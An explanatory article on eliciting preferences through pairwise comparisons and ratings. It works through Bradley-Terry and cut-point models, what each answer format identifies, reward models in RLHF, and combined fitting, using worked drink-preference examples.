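# Learning a person's preferences from comparisons and ratings: what each kind of answer lets a preference model represent

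## Two ways of asking, and what a preference model is

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people what they want, usually so that an adviser or a computer system can act on the answer. For example, a program that helps someone choose a drink can ask "Do you prefer water or soda?" or "How much do you enjoy water, from -10 to 10?" The first answer compares two drinks, while the second rates water on its own. These forms of question, called elicitation formats, are both old and common. Systems that learn from people, from film recommenders to chatbots, use one or both.

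The format of the question limits what the answers can reveal. A comparison can show that someone prefers water to soda, but not whether they like both drinks or dislike both. Ratings on a whole-number scale can miss small differences, so someone who rates both drinks at 6 may still choose water every time.

### The kinds of answer

In a pairwise answer, a person says which of two options they prefer. The answer is graded if they also say by how much, as in "I much prefer juice to soda". Lambert's lecture on training language models, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives two graded scales. One has five points and runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The other, which Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models, has eight points and no tie, so the person has to favor one option.

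A scalar answer, or rating, scores one option on its own. The scale may run from -10 to 10 or consist of five stars. A thumbs up or down is a rating on a two-point scale.

Even when both methods produce numerical scores, it matters whether people score a response on its own or beside another. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators (people who judge text for a research team or company) scored pairs of language-model responses side by side, from 1 to 7. The researchers compared the resulting order with the order from scores that annotators had given to each response separately. Over 500 comparisons, the two were inconsistent 58% of the time.

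A choice from a longer menu breaks down into pairwise comparisons. If a person picks juice from a menu of water, soda and juice, we learn that they prefer juice to each of the other drinks, but not whether they prefer water or soda.

The two drink questions at the start also differ in subject. "Prefer" covers everything that matters to the person, including health and price, while "enjoy" covers only one of those things. A person can therefore enjoy soda more but prefer water without being inconsistent. A fair test of the two formats has to keep the subject the same, for example by comparing answers to "Which do you enjoy more, water or soda?" with answers to "How much do you enjoy water?" and "How much do you enjoy soda?"

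### From answers to a model

A preference model is a rule, fitted to a person's answers, that predicts which options they prefer or how good they find them. Most such models assume that each option has a latent score, an unobserved number that influences the answers. If juice has a higher latent score than soda, the model predicts that the person will usually choose juice, and it treats their rating of juice as an imprecise measure of juice's score. Choices and ratings don't match the scores exactly because people make mistakes, get bored and change their minds.

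The latent score is an assumption, and some patterns of answers contradict it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, observe that most statistical work on comparisons assumes that true scores exist. They start from the comparisons instead and work out when a set of scores could reproduce them. If a person consistently picks juice over water, water over soda, and soda over juice, no set of scores fits those choices, because juice would have to score both higher and lower than soda.

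A reward model is a preference model that scores an AI system's outputs, and developers use the scores to train the system or to select among its outputs. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores. A single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's taste, which Lambert regards as impossible to do perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model a proxy and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute measure. A response that scores 2.3 may be good or poor. Developers can, however, check whether the model predicts comparisons that they held back from its training.

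### Scales, and what answers identify

How much we can conclude from a number depends on the type of scale it belongs to. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. Three of these types matter for preferences.

An ordinal scale shows only the order of items. For example, the Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 9 and 10. Any other numbers that kept the same order would work equally well. A person who ranks juice first, water second and soda third is also giving ordinal information.

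On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero point is set by convention. Celsius is the standard example. 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, because zero Celsius is not an absence of temperature. With an interval scale of enjoyment, one could say that juice beats water by twice as much as water beats soda.

A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so ratios between its values are meaningful. Saying that a person enjoys juice twice as much as water requires a ratio scale.

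It is less clear whether a rating from -10 to 10 is ordinal or cardinal. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, treats ratings as cardinal, meaning that they carry amounts as well as order, though with calibration problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* is more cautious, finding no obvious reason to think that when people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. It seems better to start without assuming equal steps, since recording answers as numbers does not make the steps equal. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and that averages computed from them are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal. He still did not forbid averaging, because it often led to useful results.

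Unlike a bare ranking, a scale from -10 to 10 has a marked zero. If the person takes 0 to mean "neither enjoy nor dislike", the sign of a rating shows whether they enjoy or dislike the item, even where the size is doubtful. The zero alone doesn't make this a ratio scale, because reading 8 as twice 4 also requires equal steps between ratings.

Statisticians call a quantity identified when no other value would explain the data equally well. Suppose a person prefers juice to water and water to soda. Latent scores of 3, 2 and 1 explain those answers, but so do 103, 102 and 101, or -1, -2 and -30. The answers identify the order of the drinks, but not how large the gaps are or whether the person likes any of the three. Even a thousand more comparisons among the same drinks would not show whether the person likes any of them. A single rating of -2 for soda would be evidence that the person dislikes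 it, provided they use zero as the scale intends.

An analyst can learn more from the same answers by making assumptions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for turning comparisons into scores, a wider gap between two drinks' scores makes the choice between them more predictable, so how often someone picks juice over water carries information about the gap. Even then, as Pukdee and colleagues note, the comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant shift, because adding 100 to every drink's score leaves every predicted choice the same. What the analyst learns about gaps this way also depends on the formula as much as on the answers.

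### Where each format is in use

Developers of language models mostly train on comparisons. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces each pairwise answer to a chosen and a rejected response and treats ratings as secondary. This discards the strength of the preference, so "slightly better" and "far better" are recorded the same way. However, developers often collect feedback on finer scales. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) cites AI developers who used scales of 3 to 19 points.

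A common argument for comparisons is that people find them easier than assigning well-calibrated scores. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, are less sure, because a comparison requires keeping two things in mind at once, which can be hard with texts or videos. They add that the extra effort may produce more thoughtful answers. The difficulty probably depends on the options, since two ten-page reports are harder to compare than water and soda.

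Recommender systems rely on ratings. The film database IMDb uses a ten-point scale, Amazon uses five points, and social media platforms collect likes. Rating an item often takes a single click, so companies can collect many ratings. Fageot and colleagues point out that many items get the highest rating, which leaves the system unable to distinguish excellent items from very good ones. Comparing two of these top-rated items still shows which one the user prefers.

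Recommenders can also ask for choices, particularly when a new user has no history. Fink (2025) tested four ways of collecting new users' preferences in an app for leisure activities: swiping, rating, choosing between two items and choosing among four. The four-item choice had a good completion rate, but it took significantly longer than the other methods and gave a less accurate profile than either ratings or two-item choices. This is one thesis about one app, but it suggests that putting more options in each question has drawbacks.

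Decision analysis, the discipline of working through hard choices with explicit numbers, uses both ratings and comparisons. An analyst may ask a client to rate each option on each attribute, such as taste or price. To find out how much each attribute matters, the analyst then asks for comparisons, such as whether going from the worst taste to the best is worth more than going from the highest price to the lowest.

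Both formats also appear in research on behaviour support agents, programs that help people keep up a habit. In *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Krupskis (2023) describes a user who wants to drink more water and then goes to a party, where fitting in matters more to them than usual. An agent that keeps recommending water doesn't account for this change in priorities. Krupskis asked users comparative questions, while Mendez (2023), in a companion thesis, used "isolation questions", each about a single option.

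Some researchers doubt that either format is enough. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that people often give incomplete, hypothetical answers to direct questions about their values, and that these answers do not match what they do. They propose that an agent watch a person's actions, listen to the reasons the person gives for them, and ask follow-up questions about concrete situations.

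### Four separate questions

Whether comparisons and ratings "go together" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one of them does not settle the rest:

1. Are the two formats logically compatible?
2. Can one statistical model fit both kinds of answer?
3. Do a person's answers come from one stable set of preferences?
4. Can the structure of the chosen model hold those preferences?

Ratings and comparisons can easily be logically compatible. Ratings of 6 for juice, 4 for water and -2 for soda imply an order, and comparisons that follow that order agree with them. Any set of comparisons also agrees with countless sets of ratings, unless it contains a cycle, such as juice over water, water over soda and soda over juice. Ratings and comparisons contradict each other when, for example, someone rates soda higher than water for enjoyment but also says they enjoy water more. Equal ratings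 need not contradict a preference, because on a coarse scale someone can give two drinks the same rating and still prefer one.

One model can also fit both comparisons and ratings. Fageot and colleagues built one in which each option has a single latent score. A comparison depends on the gap between two options' scores, and a rating depends on the gap between one option's score and a neutral level estimated from the data. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with art experts to collect both kinds of judgment on 150 Chinese paintings. They ordered the paintings using the comparisons and tied that order to a scale from 1 to 5 using the ratings on which experts closely agreed.

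A successful fit is weak evidence about the people who answered, though. Fageot and colleagues prove that their method has exactly one best estimate for any set of answers, including answers chosen at random.

We therefore need evidence about people to tell whether stable preferences lie behind their answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which respondents gave answers without holding any opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind. They look for several signs that a preference is genuine, including whether the person gives the same answer later and when the question is reworded, acts in line with it, and holds related attitudes that fit. In their analysis of two data sets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of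 prompts.

They accept that many judgments between a clearly better and a clearly worse response rest on stable preferences, and they do not claim that all such data are this fragile. People's preferences about how much they enjoy water and soda are probably stable too. But many people asked "How much does soda help you fit in?" would be considering the question for the first time.

A model's structure also limits which preferences it can represent. If someone always wants water with meals and soda at parties, their answers are consistent and stable, but a model with one score per drink will get some of them wrong because it doesn't account for the occasion. Liscio and colleagues give a more serious example, a person who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. The TU Delft theses used a weighted tree, in which links with numerical weights connect choices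 and contexts to values such as health and enjoyment, and the model adds up the effects. This model can therefore account for the party. But adding up effects is also a restriction, because the effect of one thing sometimes depends on another. For example, ice improves a glass of water on a hot day and spoils it on a cold one.

Failures of structure and failures of stability can look the same in the data. If a person chooses water on Monday and soda on Saturday, an analyst may attribute the change to noise or conclude that the person has no settled preference, when asking where the person was drinking would have explained it.

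## What comparisons fix and what ratings fix

Even when a person's preferences are stable and can be represented by one latent score per drink, their answers don't fully determine those scores. A comparison gives information about the gap between two scores, while a rating gives information about where one score lies on the person's own scale. The standard statistical model for each format shows what remains unknown.

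### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between two latent scores into the probability of a choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, use this form:

P(i preferred to j) = sigmoid(r_i − r_j), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_i and r_j are the latent scores of options i and j, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being picked. If juice has a score of 2, water 1 and soda −1, the model predicts that the person will pick juice over water 73% of the time (a gap of 1), water over soda 88% (a gap of 2) and juice over soda 95% (a gap of 3).

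To fit the model, an analyst looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In practice this means minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores predict the choices. For one comparison it is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks juice over water and 1.31 if they pick water over juice. Each choice of juice moves the two scores slightly further apart, and each choice of water moves them closer together by a larger amount. If the person picks juice in 73 of 100 comparisons with water, these changes cancel out at a gap of 1. Developers train reward models with the same loss, but a neural network computes each score from the text of the prompt and the response, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

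The formula and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes neither. Statisticians call this shift invariance. An analyst can pick one set of scores by requiring them to average zero, but that is only a convention.

Anything two options have in common also cancels out when they are compared. Liu and colleagues show that, in a model that adds up weighted features, comparisons identify only the weights that affect differences between options. If every drink costs two euros, no number of comparisons between them will show how much the person cares about price.

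The comparisons also have to connect the options. Suppose someone compares drinks with drinks and snacks with snacks, but never a drink with a snack. We could then add 100 to every drink's score without changing the model's predictions for those comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that the scores are then not identified. They also find that, for a fixed number of answers, their bound on the error grows with the square of the number of items when the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, but with the cube when only a single pair links two groups.

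### Noise supplies the unit

A score gap of 1 is the difference in preference at which the person chooses the higher-scored option 73% of the time. We can divide the gap by a noise parameter σ, so that the probability of choosing i over j becomes sigmoid((r_i − r_j)/σ). Doubling both σ and every score leaves the probability unchanged. σ is usually set to 1, which makes the person's own inconsistency the unit of measurement.

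This creates a problem when analysts compare people. Two people may prefer juice to water by the same amount, but one answers carefully and picks juice 95% of the time, while the other is distracted and picks it 73% of the time. The model will estimate a gap between juice and water about three times as large for the careful person.

The gaps inferred from comparisons also depend on the formula. Thurstone's 1927 model assumes that a choice depends on the gap plus a normally distributed random error. It makes similar predictions to Bradley-Terry, but converts percentages into gaps differently. Preferences of 73% and 95% correspond to Bradley-Terry gaps of 1 and 3. Under Thurstone's model, the second gap is only about 2.7 times the first.

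If the answers contain no noise, they fix only the order of the scores, not a unit for measuring the gaps between them. Suppose the person picks juice over water every time. A score gap of 5 gives that choice a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. The software returns a finite number only because it stops early or penalizes large scores.

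Reward modelling comes close to this situation for a different reason: its data contain few repeated comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast it with a chatbot arena, where people compare the answers of competing language models. In the arena data they cite, 130 models took part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare a given response only once. One choice can't show whether the chosen response would win 60% or 99% of the time, so the network has to estimate the size of the gap by generalizing across similar responses.

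### Asking by how much

A more direct way to learn the size of a gap is to ask for it. Tournesol, a video recommendation platform, has contributors compare two videos with a slider, then converts the slider's position, from 0 to 100, into a number from −1 to 1 (*Tournesol*, 2021). *Solidago* (2022) describes a system for turning such comparisons into scores and simulates the answers with a Bradley-Terry model extended from two possible answers to 21.

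A graded answer can show a large gap between two options even if the person would choose the same one every time. But two people may mean different things by "much better", and the slider can't record a gap larger than its range. The answer is also still a comparison, so a contributor can put the slider at the same position for a pair of excellent videos as for a pair of terrible ones.

Ratio questions ask how many times as valuable one thing is as another, so the scale has no ends. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* introduces a web application for asking such questions about any list of items. Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports on a trial of the application. Six researchers each spent one to two hours comparing 15 pieces of research, which ranged from a forum comment to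 Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

The researchers' answers were often inconsistent. One researcher judged item M twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. This implies that M is 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. The researchers also disagreed about the overall range. One placed the best item about five orders of magnitude above the worst, and another more than twelve. They agreed much more on the order of the items.

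The analyst needs a way to reconcile such answers. Sempere finds every chain of comparisons that leads steadily up or down from an item to a reference item, multiplies the ratios along each chain, and takes the geometric mean of the results. A reader of the post suggested instead placing the items on a logarithmic scale and choosing the positions that minimize the squared differences between the fitted gaps and the stated ones. On that scale, "ten times as valuable" is a gap of fixed size, so a ratio question becomes a graded comparison.

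In an example from the guide to the application, a person says that A is 2 times as valuable as B, B is 10 times as valuable as C, and A is 100 times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply a ratio of 20 between A and C, which is a fifth of the stated 100. Least squares spreads this factor of 5 evenly over the three answers, changing each by a factor of 1.7. The fitted ratios are 3.4 for A to B, 17 for B to C and 58 for A to C, which are consistent because 3.4 times 17 is about 58. Sempere's method gives 45 for A to C, the geometric mean of 20 and 100.

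*The logarithmic least squares optimality of the geometric mean of weight vectors* (2017) shows that the least-squares answer is the geometric mean of the values given by all the spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of just enough comparisons to connect all the items, so it gives one consistent set of values. In the example, the three trees put the ratio of A to C at 20, 100 and 100, and the geometric mean of those numbers is 58. The least-squares problem has a unique solution that is easy to compute even when some pairs are missing, as long as the remaining comparisons connect the items.

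Ratio questions assume the missing level rather than supply it, because "twice as valuable" only makes sense if there is a zero. The application assumes that all the research has positive value. A person who enjoys water and dislikes soda has no sensible answer to "How many times as enjoyable is water?", so we have to know that the person likes both drinks before we ask.

### When the missing level matters

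A developer who only wants the best of several responses to one prompt doesn't need the level, because adding 100 to every score leaves the same response on top. As Sun and colleagues observe, the sizes of the gaps don't matter for this purpose either, so long as the scores rank the responses correctly. The level is also unnecessary for reinforcement learning on a single prompt. Adding a constant to every score raises the average score by the same amount whatever the language model writes, so it doesn't change which responses training favors.

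The level does matter when doing nothing is one of the choices. A program that can recommend a drink or recommend nothing has to determine whether the best drink is good enough to recommend. A developer who wants a chatbot to withhold poor answers needs a threshold, which will be arbitrary if the zero of the scores is arbitrary. Comparisons can help if the options include a neutral one. If someone prefers water to no drink, and no drink to soda, then the neutral point lies between water and soda. This works well for drinks, but the neutral alternative to a mediocre essay is harder to identify. Ratings can supply a level more generally, which is one reason to fit one model to both formats.

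Suppose a reward model gives 2 to an answer about tax and 1 to a poem. If annotators only compared responses to the same prompt, we can't conclude that the tax answer is better, because the scores for each prompt include an unknown constant. Comparisons across prompts could determine the differences between these constants, and Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt.

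A developer may instead want to know whether improving the tax answer matters more than improving the poem. Answering this requires a common unit but not a common level, because the constants cancel out of each improvement. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that ordinary comparison data don't provide a common unit.

### The argument for cardinal feedback

Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem is that no algorithm using only comparisons of responses to the same prompt can find the most preferred language model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models.

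The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model A gives the better response to the first, and model B to the second. Two developers agree about both comparisons, but one cares more about the first prompt and should choose A, while the other cares more about the second and should choose B. Since their comparison data are identical, any algorithm will select the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong choice for one of them. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not help.

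The paper's example compares two models on three prompts. On one prompt, model A avoids a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B is better by 0.2 units on each of the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better overall.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley-Terry model can't recover the sizes of improvements from the noise in people's choices. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling error over the same text with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. This criticism seems to me only partly right about the formula but wholly right about the data, because choice frequencies measure how easily people can tell which response is better, and an unimportant difference can be very easy to see.

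Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Money provides a common unit because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar whatever the prompt. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6 to 10% longer than just choosing a response. Whitfill and Slocum then compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, with their variant, which trains it on the dollar amounts.

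In the first experiment, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which model they preferred as a whole. The payment method favored the model annotators preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the payment method matched their preference 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

The second experiment replaced people with an existing reward model, which gave the payment method the exact strength of each preference and gave DPO only the direction. The payment method's average score from that same reward model was 50% higher than DPO's. This shows how useful it would be to know preference strengths perfectly, but people can't provide them that precisely.

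The third experiment used the real payments in ordinary chatbot training. On pairs held back from training, the payment method picked the preferred response 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%. When larger payments counted for more, the payment method scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. The payment method did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% compared with 66.7% for DPO, as one would expect if it concentrates on more important differences. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model with GPT-4, it won 5.9% of contests, while DPO won 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, though both rates are low.

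The theorem is correct, but it assumes that every comparison concerns a single prompt, which is narrower than the phrase "ordinal data" suggests. A developer could also ask, "Would you rather fix the medical error or make both style improvements?" This is still an ordinary comparison, with no numbers in the answer, and it settles the example. The first experiment used comparisons of this kind, between whole models, as its standard of correctness. The theorem also shows only that every algorithm fails for some preferences, not that failures are common. DPO chose correctly in most of the 401 cases.

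The payments were hypothetical, and interpreting them also requires assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to an annotator however much they have already spent. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, which treats a person who cares intensely about the responses like one who hardly cares. A payment for replacing one response with another is a graded comparison, not a rating, because it measures how much better one response is than the other but not how good either one is. These results therefore support asking people how strongly they prefer one response to another, but they don't show that developers should ask people to rate responses separately.

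### Inferring strength without asking

Collecting choices may also provide information about preference strength. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, and annotators are more likely to agree when one response is much better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such signals without assuming that a two-second answer means the same thing for everyone. It ranks comparisons by strength within a group, such as one annotator's answers, and ignores the exact times.

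Suppose someone picks juice over soda in 1.2 seconds, water over soda in 1.7 seconds and juice over water in 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank aims to fit scores so that faster choices have larger gaps, which makes the juice-soda gap the largest. It also adds an artificial comparison with a gap fixed at zero and ranks it last, which pushes the chosen drink's score above the other's in every comparison.

The method calculates the probability of this ranking one place at a time. At each place, a comparison's chance of coming next is e raised to its gap, divided by the sum of the same quantity over everything not yet ranked. With scores of 2 for juice, 1 for water and −1 for soda, the gaps are 3, 2 and 1. The probabilities for the three places are 64%, 67% and 73%, which multiply to 31% for the whole ranking. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed ranking more probable. With only one comparison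 in the group, the calculation reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can mix choices that have a strength signal with choices that don't.

In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61 to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on real text from MultiPref, a data set in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. Ranking by annotator agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Response times did not help, perhaps because the annotators also had to write justifications and fill in other fields. Explicit answers of "slightly" or "clearly" better added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

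However, agreement between annotators is an awkward measure of how strongly one person prefers something. If three of four people prefer juice to water, each may have a strong preference, and the split may reflect different tastes. For a program that learns what one user wants, the closest equivalent would be to repeat the question, which would take more of the user's time. The artificial comparison also sets only the point where the gap between two drinks is zero. It doesn't identify a drink that the person neither likes nor dislikes, so the level is still unknown.

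### Ratings and cut-points

A common model of ratings also starts from a latent score. It assumes that the person divides the range of possible scores at a series of cut-points, and gives a higher rating as the score passes each one. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, the model works with probabilities:

P(rating at most k) = sigmoid(c_k − r)

Here r is the option's latent score and c_k is the cut-point between ratings k and k + 1. Take a five-star scale with cut-points at −3, −1, 1 and 3. Juice has a score of 2, so its probability of getting at most three stars is sigmoid(1 − 2), or 27%, and its probability of getting at most four is sigmoid(3 − 2), or 73%. The difference, 46%, is the probability of exactly four stars. Juice gets five stars 27% of the time and three stars 22% of the time.

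The cut-points don't have to be evenly spaced, so the steps on the scale can differ in size. If someone gives five stars only to the best drink they have ever had, the analyst can represent this with a very high final cut-point.

Ratings fix the score's position relative to the cut-points. They don't give the score an absolute value either, because adding 100 to the score and to every cut-point leaves the probabilities unchanged. Knowing the relative position is useful when the points on the scale have a clear meaning. For example, on a scale from −10 to 10 with a marked zero, the cut-points on either side of zero separate dislike from enjoyment.

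Ratings become much less informative near the ends of the scale. With the cut-points above, a drink with a score of 5 gets five stars 88% of the time, and a drink with a score of 8 gets five stars 99% of the time. If the person rates each drink once, the ratings will be equal about 88% of the time. If the person compared the two drinks once instead, they would choose the one with the higher score 95% of the time. More levels at the top would help, but only if the person used them consistently.

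### Raters who use the scale differently

Cut-points vary from person to person. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives the example of a lenient reviewer who scores everything between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who scores everything between 0 and 0.4. Subtracting each reviewer's average would correct for that difference. But one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 may correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9, and there may be no single shift or rescaling that fits all of their scores. Wang and Shah quote the program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried to correct for differences between reviewers and found that doing so generally did significant harm.

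Wang and Shah show that ratings can contain slightly more trustworthy information than their order, although many researchers have concluded that only the order of each person's ratings is trustworthy. In their example, each of two reviewers scores one of two papers, chosen at random. The only assumption is that each reviewer would give a better paper a higher score. Since neither reviewer sees both papers, the order of each person's ratings contains no information.

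Choosing the paper with the higher score doesn't reliably beat guessing. Suppose the strict reviewer would give 0.3 to the better paper and 0.1 to the worse, while the lenient reviewer would give 0.9 and 0.7. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.9 and the worse paper scores 0.1, so the choice is right. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, it scores 0.7 and the better paper scores 0.3, so the choice is wrong. Each case happens half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing for all possible reviewers.

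A rule that includes some randomness can do better than guessing. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the difference between the scores. In the example, the scores differ by 0.8 when the higher-scored paper is better and by only 0.4 when it is worse. One version of the rule picks the better paper 72% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, or 54% overall. The advantage is small, but the rule has some advantage whatever the two reviewers' habits are.

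Using only one person's ratings avoids differences between people, but not changes over time. Someone who has just tried several unpleasant drinks may rate the next one generously. If their cut-points drift between Monday and Friday, their ratings from the two days are like ratings from two different people, and an analyst can mistake a change in standards for a change in taste.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculate how many users are needed to rank items from ratings when the users' cut-points are unknown. In their model, everyone agrees about the order of the items and answers without error, but each user has a single unknown cut-point and likes everything above it. A user's ratings can separate two items only if the cut-point falls between them. A nearly perfect ranking of n items therefore requires the number of users to grow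 in proportion to n². With comparisons, the number of answers grows only in proportion to n log n, because any user can order any pair.

For 100 items, n² is 10,000, while n log n is about 660 using base-2 logarithms. These figures illustrate growth rates and are not exact requirements. Getting a perfect ranking from ratings would take infinitely many users on average, because some pairs of items may be so close that a threshold almost never falls between them. Users help most when their thresholds fall where many items are close together. If people readily give a thumbs up, their ratings will separate bad items from acceptable ones but reveal little about the best.

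This comparison of the formats is biased against ratings, because the model assumes people can order two almost identical items without error. Under Bradley-Terry, a choice between nearly equal options is close to a coin toss, so real comparisons would also need many repetitions. Still, the model shows that a single user with one fixed threshold can only sort drinks into two groups, however many drinks they rate.

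### Accuracy and effort

Ratings should in principle contain more information than comparisons, but they don't necessarily do so in practice. We can turn two ratings into a comparison by seeing which is higher, but we can't recover the ratings from the comparison. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing data cannot add information about the thing measured. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that this argument applies only if people make the same kind of errors in both formats, and experiments show that they don't.

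Shah and colleagues ran seven such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, who either gave a number for each item or saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number. To compare accuracy, the researchers converted the numbers into choices, counting ties as half an error.

| Task | Error, choosing | Error, scoring | Median time, choosing | Median time, scoring |
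|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Estimating ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

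Choosing was faster and more accurate in every task. The times are for a whole task, so they don't show how long a single comparison takes. The improvement in accuracy was largest for distances between cities, where many people can tell which of two distances is longer but have little idea of the number of miles. It was only 2 and 5 percentage points for taglines and search results, which are closer to ordinary preferences. Those two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" in their rows means the share of answers that disagreed with one another.

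Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee better final estimates, since each choice carries less information than a number. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the underlying quantities from the answers of five randomly selected workers at a time, using Thurstone's model for the choices. For distances, choices gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, scores gave slightly lower error than choices (0.350 against 0.358). Choices gave a more accurate order in all three tasks they tested this way.

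Before measuring the squared error, however, the researchers rescaled both sets of estimates to run from −1 to 1, like the true values. This supplied the level and unit that comparisons lack. The test shows that choices can recover the relative spacing of items well, but not that they can replace ratings when someone needs to know whether an item is good or bad.

Shah and colleagues also prove that the better format depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on the number of items or answers. Their upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out at what noise levels one format overtakes the other. They suggest trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. Preferences have no known answers, so the nearest substitute is to ask the same person the same questions again. This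 measures only consistency, so someone who gives every drink five stars would show no noise even if they prefer some drinks to others.

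## Fitting both kinds of answer in one model

An analyst can use comparisons to work out how far apart drinks are on a scale, and a rating to fix where they all sit on it. Suppose a person gives three answers, all in points of the same size: water is 4 points better than soda, soda is 1 point worse than juice, and water is a 7. The comparisons connect soda and juice to water, so soda must be a 3 and juice a 4, even though the person rated only water.

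With three answers and three unknown scores, the model would fit perfectly whatever the person had said. A rating of −2 for water, for example, would have given −6 for soda and −5 for juice, and the fit would still be perfect. We need at least one more answer to find out whether the two formats agree.

Suppose the person now rates soda at 5. Their ratings put water 2 points above soda, while their comparison put it 4 points above, so no set of scores matches all four answers. Least squares chooses the scores that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

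(water − soda − 4)² + (soda − juice + 1)² + (water − 7)² + (soda − 5)²

The solution is 7.67 for water, 4.33 for soda and 5.33 for juice.

| Answer | Stated | Fitted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water minus soda | 4 | 3.33 | −0.67 |
| Soda minus juice | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rating of water | 7 | 7.67 | +0.67 |
| Rating of soda | 5 | 4.33 | −0.67 |

The model spreads the 2 points of disagreement evenly over the three answers about water and soda. It still fits the comparison of soda with juice exactly, since it can always adjust juice's score to match. As a result, juice has risen from 4 to 5.33, although the person said nothing new about it. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, describe the same effect in a larger model. After enough comparisons, a rating of one item can even reverse the estimated order of two others.

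Equal weights imply that the two formats are equally accurate. An analyst who thinks otherwise can divide each squared error by the variance expected for that kind of answer. The disagreement then splits in proportion to the variances. With a typical error of 1 point for comparisons and 2 for ratings, the scores become 7.89, 4.11 and 5.11. If the errors are swapped, the scores become 7.33, 4.67 and 5.67.

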